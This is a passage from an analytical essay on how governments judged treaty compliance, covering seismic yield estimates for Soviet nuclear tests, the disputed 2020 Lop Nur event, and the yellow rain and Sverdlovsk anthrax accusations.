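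Officials in the 1980s did not have the Kazakh curve. They used the Nevada curve and first subtracted a correction from the magnitude of each Soviet test. In 1977 the government had set this correction at 0.2. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, argued that it should be about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. The largest Soviet tests had risen from magnitude 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976. Using Evernden and Marsh's own version of the Nevada curve, the yield of a magnitude 6.2 test depends on the correction as follows:

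| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

Evernden and Marsh had evidence for their figure that did not depend on trusting Moscow. Explosions also produce surface waves, which lose little energy in the rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did, and a correction of 0.45 made the two estimates agree for the tests at Semipalatinsk. The travel times of P waves to Soviet seismic stations also supported 0.45. A method based on the shape of the waves gave 0.35, so specialists had not fully agreed, but both figures were well above 0.2. Evernden had helped discover the difference between the sites in the early 1970s, so he was defending his own work.

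Even a perfect correction would have left random error. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that officials often put the uncertainty of a yield estimate at a factor of two. This means that a test estimated at 150 kilotons has a 95 percent chance of having a true yield between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half its tests will appear to exceed it, and after ten tests at least one almost certainly will. An estimate above 150 kilotons is only about 1.6 times as likely when the true yield is 200 kilotons as when it is 150, so by Bayes' rule one such estimate should hardly change an analyst's mind.

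The Office of Technology Assessment also reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, with the exact number depending on the method used. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Statistical studies, including one by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with observing the limit.

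A wrong correction does more damage than random error because it pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging more tests makes the result more precise but no more accurate. An analyst who used too small a correction would have estimated that one large Soviet test after another was above the limit, the same pattern that steady cheating would produce.

Some critics thought the larger correction would excuse cheating. Their worry was reasonable, because no American had measured a Soviet weapons test on site, and an analyst convinced of Soviet good faith could have chosen whatever correction made the tests legal. Each additional 0.1 of correction cut the estimated yield by a quarter, and a correction of 0.50 would have brought even a magnitude 6.2 test down to 150 kilotons.

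One of Evernden and Marsh's supporting arguments was itself a form of mirror imaging. They assumed that Soviet and American weapons were similar in design and found that a correction close to theirs made the two countries' testing programmes look alike. Their seismic evidence did not rely on this assumption. Their correction also did not clear the Soviet Union completely, because the five largest tests still averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought that these tests might have been slightly over the treaty limit, that the correction might still be too small, or that local rock might have affected the seismic waves.

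### The charge of 1987 and its withdrawal

Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that the six agencies involved split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense believed that it had, while the State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA did not. The agencies disagreed mainly about the correction.

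President Reagan broke the tie in March 1987, when he reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of legal obligations under the treaty.

Hafemeister, who was on the losing side, believes the administration politicized the process to relieve pressure to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. Politics cannot be the whole explanation, because the government adopted the correction of 0.2 four years before Reagan took office. Political interest could more easily explain why officials kept the number for so long. Evernden and Marsh write that the government never gave its reasons for choosing 0.2.

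The two governments resolved the dispute by measuring explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. The Americans used CORRTEX, in which a crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole drilled beside the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable's working length shrinks gives the yield. The Office of Technology Assessment put the method's uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for large tests at the Soviet site. According to the National Academies, the experiments validated magnitude–yield relations that seismologists had already worked out for both sites. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990.

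CORRTEX measured a new explosion, not the disputed tests, and this gave analysts a firmer basis for reinterpreting the old signals. The withdrawal therefore means that the evidence no longer supported the charge, not that every Soviet test was proven to have stayed under 150 kilotons. Hafemeister thinks the on-site measurement should have been unnecessary, since geophysicists had already found the right correction. But officials who distrusted the seismologists had no reason to accept a correction on their word, and CORRTEX gave them a result that did not depend on seismic waves.

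### The Kara Sea earthquake

Under a complete test ban, analysts have to tell small explosions from earthquakes instead of judging whether an explosion was too large. On August 16, 1997, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 in the Russian Arctic. American intelligence had been watching activity at Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya, and officials suspected a nuclear test. The press reported their suspicion before the end of the month.

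Seismologists outside the government placed the event under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site, and found that its waves resembled an earthquake's. A smaller tremor followed from the same area about four hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. In November the CIA accepted that the event was not nuclear and was unconnected to the test site.

The activity at the test site and the tremor were both real, but the officials were wrong to connect them. They had good reason to look closely at a tremor in that region. However, once it appeared to have come from offshore, the activity on land should have counted for very little. The government still took more than two months to drop the suspicion.

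### The tremor near Lop Nur

The event of June 22, 2020 was smaller still, at magnitude 2.75, and nobody has established its cause. The US government already suspected China. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, describes a State Department compliance report issued that April. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, the department's 2020 report noted that China had been blocking international access to data from its seismic sensors. That history is a legitimate reason to consider a test more likely for China than for an average country, but it also makes it easier to read an ambiguous tremor as a test.

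American officials described the event with different degrees of certainty within a week. On February 17, 2026, Christopher Yeaw all but ruled out any cause except an explosion. IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* reported that six days later, in Geneva, he called it "a probable explosion". On the intelligence agencies' official scale, "probable" means no more than "likely". Yeaw may not have been using the scale, but a listener in Geneva could reasonably have come away with more doubt than one in Washington.

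#### Could a test have been that quiet?

The American case relies on decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary who made the charge on February 6, said that China had used decoupling to hide its tests. The technique works, and Kitov (2026) notes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the Soviet Union once used it to hide a nuclear explosion from every seismic station outside its borders.

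How much a cavity muffles an explosion depends on the rock and the cavity's shape. The best result on record, in salt, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70, according to a 2012 National Academies report cited by the Arms Control Association. The expected factor in harder rock was only 20 to 40. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it is in a salt lake, but the Arms Control Association notes that China's known tests there took place in granite and other rock. Kitov gives a factor of 5 to 10 for a long, tunnel-shaped cavity and says that gas from an explosion in hard rock may leak to the surface through cracks.

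The curves for Nevada and Kazakhstan give a rough estimate of the yield for a magnitude of 2.75, but they are unreliable at this size because seismologists fitted them to much larger explosions. On the Kazakh curve, an explosion in solid rock would need a yield of about 6 tons. With a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be about 120 to 250 tons, and with a tunnel's factor of 5 to 10 it would be about 30 to 60 tons. On the Nevada curve, the yield would be about 50 tons in solid rock and 1,000 to 2,000 tons with a decoupling factor of 20 to 40. If the signal came from a nuclear explosion, it could have been anything from a small experiment to a substantial weapons test.

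Decoupling explains how a test could have produced so weak a signal, but small earthquakes and mine blasts produce signals just as weak. Evidence of a test has to come from the shape of the waves, where they originated or some other source.

#### What the seismic evidence can support

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the treaty's monitoring network. On February 6, the CTBTO (2026) said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. On February 17, after American officials had given 9:18 GMT as the time of the alleged test, the CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. The organization said it could not determine their cause with confidence from those data alone.

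Neither statement rules out a Chinese nuclear test. The network can identify tests of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that level. A well-muffled test of several hundred tons would have been too weak for it to identify. But the second statement also raises a problem for Yeaw's account of a single explosion, because the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. If the coordinates are right, one explosion cannot account for both events, though location estimates based on such weak signals may be badly wrong.

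NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 9:18. According to the Arms Control Association, its compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves (the sideways motion typical of earthquakes), which can indicate an explosion. NORSAR cautioned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one station has a good recording. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The pattern makes an explosion somewhat more probable, but a recording from one station is weak evidence for near-certainty.

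Yeaw said he based his judgment on comparing the event with past explosions and earthquakes. The known explosions at Lop Nur were far larger. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) lists ten tests there between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5, so even the smallest produced waves more than 100 times as high as those of the 2020 event. The comparison can work well at such sizes. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests. For smaller events, fewer stations record a usable signal and the waves are more complicated.

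Small tremors are also common in western China. Before he knew the time of the alleged test, Kitov searched the monitoring network's recordings from June 21 to 23, 2020, for signals that matched those of earlier events. In an area about 750 kilometres across, his program found 30 events, 12 of them on June 22. The official bulletin for the area listed only one event in those three days, and Kitov considered it too strong to be the hidden test. Two-thirds of the 30 events fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggested to him that most came from mining and other industry.

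Kitov's count makes an innocent explanation more plausible, but no analyst had reviewed the 30 events. They occurred mainly in places with a record of seismic activity, and some were in the far corners of the area. Counting only small events near the test site, with waves like an explosion's, would give a better base rate. The time of day does little to distinguish mining from a weapons test, because 9:18 GMT was afternoon in Xinjiang, when both miners and weapons scientists would have been at work.

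#### Other evidence, and China's answer

Satellite photographs have not settled the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020 and saw no significant change. They note that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in the same tunnels without leaving a visible trace. They also found no event at the test site in public earthquake databases, but those databases evidently did not include the signals that the CTBTO and NORSAR later described.

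The US government may have unpublished evidence. *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* mentions several possibilities, including intercepted conversations among Chinese weapons scientists and radioactive particles collected by an American aircraft. Officials had not said whether they had any such evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government's confidence comes from data from one seismic station or from secret evidence that would justify it.

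Better analysis may explain why a concern in 2019 had become an accusation by 2026. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments with chemical explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped officials recognize a muffled test, and the Redwood Coast group guesses that AI played a part. But the accusation also supported American policy. In October 2025, President Trump had announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this announcement just before accusing China. China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless and a pretext for American tests. Washington's motive is a reason to examine the evidence carefully, but it doesn't change what happened underground in 2020.

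*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German research institute SWP, concludes that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but that Germany should seriously consider the possibility of a Chinese violation. One reason it gives is that Beijing has offered no convincing explanation and has not answered calls for openness. This deserves some weight, because China could probably do a lot to clear itself. It runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to outsiders, and Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, argues that data from more stations could settle the question. But China keeps much about its nuclear forces secret whether or not it is testing, so its silence is only modest evidence of guilt.

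The treaty provides ways to investigate disputed events, but governments can use them only once it enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. As with the Soviet tests of the 1980s, the accusation concerns a country's duties under a treaty it has signed but which is not yet in force, though this time there has been no joint measurement.

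The United States has continued to work on the technical problem alone. On September 30, 2026, it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site to improve its ability to detect decoupled, or muffled, nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The Energy Department said it would use the data to check its models and refine its detection algorithms. The results may make it easier to recognize a muffled explosion in Nevada, but analysts will have to correct for the difference between the rock there and at Lop Nur before they apply the results to the 2020 signal.

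## Why did the Sverdlovsk charge hold up when the yellow rain charge did not?

In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ and toxin weapons. One charge was that Moscow had given its allies in Southeast Asia a fungal poison, known as yellow rain, which they sprayed from aircraft. The other was that an accident at a secret military laboratory had caused an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Both charges relied on second-hand testimony and secret intelligence, and Moscow denied both. Each case also had a rival natural explanation, which was correct for the yellow material but not for the anthrax.

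### A poison to fit the symptoms

The Hmong are a highland people of Laos whom the CIA recruited to fight the communists during the Vietnam War. After the communists won in 1975, Laotian and Vietnamese forces attacked the Hmong who kept resisting, and tens of thousands fled to camps in Thailand. Some of them said that aircraft had dropped poison on their villages. Similar reports came from Cambodia after Vietnam invaded in 1978, and from Afghanistan after the Soviet invasion of 1979. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) gives totals for Laos of 260 alleged attacks and at least 6,500 deaths by the end of 1981. When the US embassy in Bangkok first sent such accounts to Washington, in 1978, it warned that they were "raw information rather than confirmed fact" (Meselson and Robinson, 2008, *The Yellow Rain Affair*).

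About 70% of the refugee reports described an oily yellow liquid that sounded like rain as it fell. Refugees said it caused vomiting, bleeding and blisters, a combination that fitted no known chemical weapon. Army chemists found no known chemical agent in the samples. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist at an Army medical intelligence centre, suggested trichothecenes, a family of poisons made by moulds that grow on grain, as the cause. The idea was reasonable, because the symptoms seemed to match and Soviet scientists had studied these toxins intensively after mouldy grain killed thousands of peasants in 1944.

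The first test to support Watson's idea was on a plant sample from Cambodia, where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill in March 1981. The soldiers had seen no aircraft spraying and no chemical shells. An embassy doctor who examined patients blamed malaria, other natural diseases and perhaps battle fatigue. Someone noted mould growing on the sample before part of it reached a University of Minnesota laboratory in July. The laboratory reported three trichothecenes, and Watson told the other intelligence agencies on August 17. On September 13 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had "physical evidence" of toxin warfare, which consisted of a single unconfirmed analysis. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) quotes a declassified memorandum in which Watson recorded that she and her colleagues had thought it "ill-advised" to publish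 the result without further tests.

A Rutgers University chemist also found trichothecenes in a yellow powder that ABC News had brought back from a refugee camp. In all, the two university laboratories reported traces of the toxins in six environmental samples and in the blood, urine or tissue of 20 people. In February 1982 a special National Intelligence Estimate concluded that the Soviet Union had developed the toxins and helped its allies turn them into weapons. The estimate acknowledged that the evidence of the Soviet role was not scientific proof but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

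Tucker writes that no single piece of the yellow rain evidence was strong enough on its own, but that together the pieces seemed coherent. They were also less independent than they looked, because refugees had described the symptoms that suggested the toxin, and refugees and resistance fighters had supplied most of the samples.

### How pollen became part of the weapon

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, looked at a sample of yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. American, Australian, Canadian, French, Swedish and Thai scientists between them examined at least 100 samples of the yellow spots and powders and found that all of them were mostly pollen.

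American officials concluded that the Soviets had added the pollen. At a press briefing in November 1982, Watson said that the agent poisoned people through the skin while wet, and that once it dried, the pollen became a dust of the right size to lodge in the lungs. She called it "a very clever, clever mixture". When a journalist later asked John Hawes, a State Department official, why every sample contained pollen, he replied, "I have no idea how the Soviets produce this stuff."

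This is an unusually clear case of confirmation bias. Nobody had predicted pollen from the weapon theory, so finding it in every sample should have counted heavily against the theory. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that the yellow material was a weapon, and judged pollen in every sample to be 100 times as probable if the material was natural. The odds of a weapon would fall from 9:1 to 9:100, a probability of about 8%. The officials instead explained the pollen as an ingredient of the weapon, and so gave it no weight against the theory.

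Their explanation could also be tested, and it failed. The dried material did not readily turn into dust. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots, even on the same leaf, had the same mixture. A factory product would have been more uniform. The grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, recognized the spots as bee faeces when he heard them described.

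Entomologists did not yet know whether Asian honeybees defecated in swarms. In March 1984 Seeley went to Thailand to find out, with the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson and a Thai bee expert. They saw great numbers of bees leave their nests, fly too high to be easily visible, and cover an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots. It later emerged that in 1976 some villagers in China's Jiangsu province had made the same mistake as the Hmong, taking yellow showers for poison sprayed from aircraft. Scientists from Nanjing University traced the showers to bees and published their findings in 1977, four years before Haig's speech.

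The discovery that the samples were bee droppings left the charge without any sample of the supposed weapon. It also damaged the testimony, because the witnesses had identified harmless droppings as the poison that killed their neighbours. It did not prove that nobody had been gassed, because bee droppings could not explain the bleeding that witnesses reported.

### Faults in the interviews and samples

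The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin examined the records of 217 interviews, 193 of them with Hmong refugees. Only 8% of the people interviewed reported bloody vomiting, 10% bloody diarrhoea and 21% rashes or blisters. Five of the 217 described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report to Congress. So officials had largely created the match with trichothecene poisoning, which had started the toxin theory, by combining different people's complaints.

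The interviewers made basic survey mistakes. An Army team's questionnaire began by asking about the refugee's health "prior to this incident" and where the refugee had been when it happened, which assumed an attack. The interpreters chose only people who said they had witnessed one, so the team could not learn how many of their neighbours had noticed nothing. Many refugees also hoped for asylum in the West, so they had a reason to please American officials.

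In November 1983, a joint team from the Defense and State Departments began a more careful investigation in Thailand. It re-interviewed earlier witnesses and looked for other people from the same places. One man who had said he saw gas attacks "with his own eyes" now said that others had told him about them. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly happened, said he had never experienced one. The team also investigated 36 suspected new attacks in the seven months to June 1984 and found no medical evidence to confirm any of them. In November 1985 it told Washington that the information on yellow rain was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government did not publish this finding, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it only from declassified telegrams.

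The laboratory evidence also weakened. The US Army tested more than 80 environmental samples with a more rigorous method and found no trichothecenes, and by 1992 it put the total tested at 251. Porton Down found none in about 50 environmental samples and 20 samples of blood and urine. Neither the Army nor Porton Down found any in its portion of a yellow powder from Laos, in which the Minnesota laboratory had reported its highest result, 143 parts per million of one toxin.

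Contamination may explain the early positives. In the previous four years, the Minnesota laboratory had published more than 20 papers on work with substantial amounts of trichothecenes, and a trace left on glassware could have produced a false positive. Alternatively, the toxins may have been present naturally, although Haig had said they were not indigenous to the region. Canadian scientists found trichothecenes in the blood of 5 out of 270 people in Thailand who had not reported an attack. Watson objected that these people were a poor comparison for villagers because they ate refrigerated food, in which moulds could make the toxin.

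The government had few good comparisons of its own. To interpret toxin in a supposed victim's blood, analysts needed to test people who ate the same food but had not been attacked. Officials had not established that their controls shared the victims' diet. They also could not show who had handled most of the samples between the alleged attack and the laboratory, so they could not rule out contamination or substitution.

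The surviving records conflict even on how many controls tested positive. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 military intelligence report in which 24 of 146 controls tested positive. Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, report that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and every control was negative. A positive test is informative evidence of an attack if the second account is right, but nearly worthless if the first is. The number 146 appears in both, so one account may have mislabelled the group.

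### The case for the defence

Defenders of the yellow rain charge argue that the toxins had decayed before the government laboratories tested for them. A US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappeared from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson reply that the pure toxins are stable and that nobody has shown them decaying under the conditions in which the laboratories kept the samples. Decay would also cast doubt on the positive results. The Minnesota laboratory received its most toxic sample seven months after the alleged attack, although a dry powder might keep its toxin longer than a leaf. In monkeys, a breakdown product of the main toxin was a useful sign of poisoning in the blood for only about six hours, but refugees usually gave blood weeks after they said they had been attacked.

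Another argument for the yellow rain charge is that the reports matched the fighting. Katz and Singer found that more than 60% of the reports from 1979 to 1982 were consistent with other intelligence, including known battles and the flight paths of aircraft. This shows that many refugees were describing places where there was a war. To show that the aircraft carried poison, analysts would also need to know how often flights and battles occurred near villages where nobody reported gas. One Hmong woman told the Defense-State team that aircraft flew over her village every two or three days, so almost any date she gave would have matched a flight. Three families from another village could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months.

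The bee explanation also has gaps. Some refugees described red, green or white smoke, and about a quarter of the alleged attacks did not come from the air. Bees also live in peaceful places, yet the reports came from war zones. Meselson answers that people handed in samples where American officials were asking for them. He and Robinson attribute the illnesses to disease, explosions, smoke and perhaps tear gas, and say refugees then linked these illnesses to the yellow spots. H. Bruno Schiefer, a Canadian veterinary pathologist, thought it highly unlikely that imagination, fabrication or propaganda could account for the essentials of so many reports.

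Katz and Singer made the most thorough attempt to defend part of the charge. In 2007 they published an analysis of 8,529 declassified pages and interviews with 48 experts, 20 of whom had investigated the original allegations. They sorted the evidence into 12 blocks, rated each block's reliability and its support for three hypotheses, and combined the ratings into scores of up to 10. The hypothesis of deliberate attacks averaged 7.64, natural causes 5.42 and fabrication 3. They concluded that somebody had used lethal chemical or toxin weapons, but they could not identify the agent, the intent or the source.

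Katz and Singer assigned the ratings themselves and acknowledge that bias could greatly affect the results. Several blocks of evidence, including the refugee interviews and the list of attacks, draw on the same testimony, so the averages count it more than once. They also scored natural causes and mistaken reports as separate hypotheses, although the critics' explanation combines the two. Their method gave the right answer for Sverdlovsk and for some Sherlock Holmes stories, but others had already solved those cases. Both sides also had a stake in the outcome, since Katz was a consultant to the State Department and Meselson was defending his own theory.

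Katz and Singer trusted testimony from before 1983 more than later testimony, because refugees had since learned what they could gain by claiming to be victims. But when the Defense-State team asked witnesses again about their earlier claims, some withdrew them. Investigators never recovered a contaminated rocket or shell from hundreds of alleged attacks. A retired CIA officer who served in the region from 1981 to 1983 wrote that he and his colleagues had questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers, none of whom knew of such weapons. If attacks had been as common as the government said, either the search for munitions or the questioning of soldiers should have produced some evidence.

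Some chemical use remains possible, and Meselson and Robinson accept that riot-control agents were in use. But even Katz and Singer's conclusion falls short of the original charge, which named a toxin and blamed the Soviet Union. The US government has nevertheless stood by that charge. The Reagan administration repeated it in its 1987 compliance report. In 1991, however, Robert Gates, then the nominee for CIA director, admitted that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan had been "false", at a hearing that also covered charges of politicized analysis. According to *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021), published by ADST, which records diplomats' recollections, the government has never rescinded its claims. Gary Crocker, who led the American investigation, was still convinced that a trichothecene was to blame.

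### How much proof does an accusation need?

Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, argued in an interview with Tucker that the evidence may not have been enough to "convict" the Soviet Union but did justify expressing concern publicly. He said that waiting for scientific proof would have put thousands of lives at risk. He also said that "the world is not a courtroom", and feared that rigid standards would let future violators escape any penalty.

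Meselson and his colleagues reply that the agencies skipped their normal procedures for checking laboratory and field reports, and so supported a conclusion that "should have been regarded only as a hypothesis". They add that the administration did not ask the president's science adviser, the Defense Science Board or the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate the evidence before setting its policy.

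Feith and Meselson could both be right, because they are largely answering different questions. Feith argues that the threshold for speaking should be low if silence might lead to thousands of deaths, while Meselson addresses how probable this violation was.

Feith's argument supports a milder statement than the one Haig made. Haig could have said that refugees were reporting gas attacks, that one sample had tested positive and that the United States wanted an international investigation. Instead, he presented the toxin as established. Urgency does not explain this well, since a State Department official had advised him on September 3 to keep the result from the press for the moment to secure "the maximum impact". Waiting for the Army's own tests would have meant a serious delay, because the Army had no reliable method until October 1982. But Haig could have expressed concern without them,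 and he could have asked another laboratory to test part of the first sample.

Tucker proposes two standards of proof. To raise a concern or request an inspection, a government would need to show that a violation was more likely than not. To seek punishment, it would need something close to the proof required in a criminal trial. He adds that, under either standard, the only doubts left should be ones that careful work could not resolve. The yellow rain charge would not have met that condition.

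### Anthrax in a closed city

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, was an industrial city of 1.2 million people, closed to most foreigners. In October 1979 American intelligence agencies heard rumours of a deadly accident at a biological warfare institute there. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), the CIA at first judged the evidence insufficient. Analysts then reviewed satellite photographs and intercepted communications from spring 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

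By March 1980 the agencies were much more confident. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that an accident at the military facility had caused an outbreak, probably of anthrax in the lungs. The convention allows small quantities of germs for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The committee argued that so many victims implied a larger quantity, and found a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. It had considered and rejected other explanations, including a vaccine mishap.

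The State Department agreed that the accident was evidence of biological warfare stocks but thought there was too little evidence that the facility was producing weapons in 1980. This dissent was useful because it separated the cause of the outbreak from what the facility was doing at the time.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson (1986), in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, recorded their account after three days of talks with doctors who had handled the epidemic. According to this account, a plant near the city had failed to sterilize animal feed made from slaughterhouse waste. Livestock caught anthrax from the feed, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat privately. The doctors reported 96 human cases and 64 deaths, all of the deaths from intestinal anthrax. They showed photographs of damaged intestines and said that the victims'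 lungs were unharmed. They also said that the roadblocks were there to keep uninspected meat out of the city.

Meselson, who had advised the CIA on the outbreak in 1980, thought this account was plausible. He recalled at 94, in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, that his main reason was the timing. Textbooks said that anthrax took five to seven days to develop, but people in Sverdlovsk had fallen ill over six weeks. A cloud of spores would have passed in hours, while bad meat could sit in a refrigerator and infect people later. He also noticed that four villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, and thought a highway might explain it.

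In the interview Meselson said he had "no great belief" in the Soviet account, but Wampler and Blanton report that in 1988 he called it "completely plausible and consistent" with current knowledge, and that in 1989 he testified to the Senate that the evidence supported it. They suggest that the failure of the yellow rain charge probably deepened his distrust of the same agencies' claims about anthrax. That failure was a reason to check the anthrax claims carefully, but it was weak evidence about what had happened in Sverdlovsk.

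Meselson could check only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when he took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) explains that the team instead used a government list of 68 people who had died, drawn up to compensate their families, and compared it with gravestones and pathologists' notes. Guillemin directed interviews with relatives, friends and survivors to find out where each patient had lived and worked.

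The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979. Sixty of these locations were in a strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Nine patients had lived and worked outside the affected part of the city, but five of them had attended military reserve classes next to Compound 19 that week. Anthrax had also killed livestock in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

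The reservists' classes began on Monday, April 2. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and seldom blew in that direction again in April. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later. If the spores escaped on April 2, the longest incubation period among those who died was 43 days. The textbook incubation period, which had made a cloud seem impossible, came from very limited human data. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks, and that some animals fell ill only after about 90 days. Russian pathologists who had kept material from the autopsies also found that the victims had inhaled the spores.

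The map showed where the anthrax came from but not whether the laboratory had been breaking the treaty. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that might have been present in defensive research. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated as much as 10 kilograms, and American weapons experts ridiculed the team's lower figure. If the team was right about the quantity, the committee's conclusion was true but rested partly on a bad inference from the number of victims.

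Soviet insiders provided better evidence of a violation. In February 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were correct. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme who had defected, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. People who had worked in the programme later attributed the leak to maintenance staff who had failed to replace a filter. The Russian defence ministry did not accept this account, and one of its generals still denied it in 1998.

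### What separated the two cases

In Sverdlovsk, everyone agreed that people had died of anthrax, and the dispute was only about how they had caught it. In Laos and Cambodia, investigators began looking for a poison before they had established that an attack had happened, and they tried to identify the weapon from symptoms that might have had many causes.

The physical evidence from Sverdlovsk also came from sources that could have contradicted one another. The airport's weather observers, the officials who listed the dead and the vets who recorded sick sheep were not working together to support a theory about Compound 19. If the theory had been wrong, their records would probably not have pointed to the same strip of land and the same day. The yellow rain charge relied much more on a single group of witnesses, and independent laboratories that tested the samples did not confirm the toxin.

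Defenders of both charges added explanations to their theories to account for awkward facts. In the Sverdlovsk case, American analysts could not see how one cloud could cause deaths over nearly two months, so they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. This explanation was as convenient as the one for the pollen in the yellow rain, and it was also wrong, but the main theory held up without it. Such an addition is therefore a reason to suspect a theory but does not prove it false. American officials had the yellow rain samples and could have checked the pollen explanation at once, whereas nobody could check the meat explanation without visiting Sverdlovsk.

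Access mattered in both cases, though it was never complete. Laos and Vietnam kept United Nations investigators away from the alleged attack sites, and in 1982 the investigators reported that they could neither prove the allegations nor disregard them. But outsiders had access to the refugees, the bees and the samples in Thailand, which were enough to discredit most of the evidence. In Sverdlovsk, outsiders could do little until Moscow let them in, and for more than a decade the Soviet government controlled most of the medical evidence they saw.

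Independent review corrected the yellow rain charge, but it was less reliable on Sverdlovsk. The CIA sought Meselson's advice on the anthrax in 1980, and he doubted the intelligence agencies' conclusion, which was correct. He was an able scientist applying the standard medical literature, and he was right to doubt the same agencies about yellow rain. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, credits him with later reaching the opposite conclusion at Sverdlovsk. The US government has not similarly corrected its yellow rain charge.

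## Why were Iraq's early nuclear effort and India's 1998 tests missed?

Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but spent the 1980s secretly building plants to make uranium for bombs. During that time, international inspectors visited its declared reactors and found no breach. American agencies also failed to warn of India's nuclear tests in May 1998. Those tests were not a violation, because India had joined neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the test ban. The Indian case still helps explain compliance judgments because the analysts made the same kinds of mistake.

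Both cases combined failures of collection and inference. Collection fails when analysts never receive the evidence that would have settled the question, and inference fails when they have enough evidence but draw the wrong conclusion from it. As a rough test, the main problem was collection if a capable analyst who did not share the original analysts' assumptions would have reached the same conclusion from the same file. But the two are hard to separate completely, because agencies decide where to point their satellites based on what they already believe.

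### Inspectors next door to the secret work

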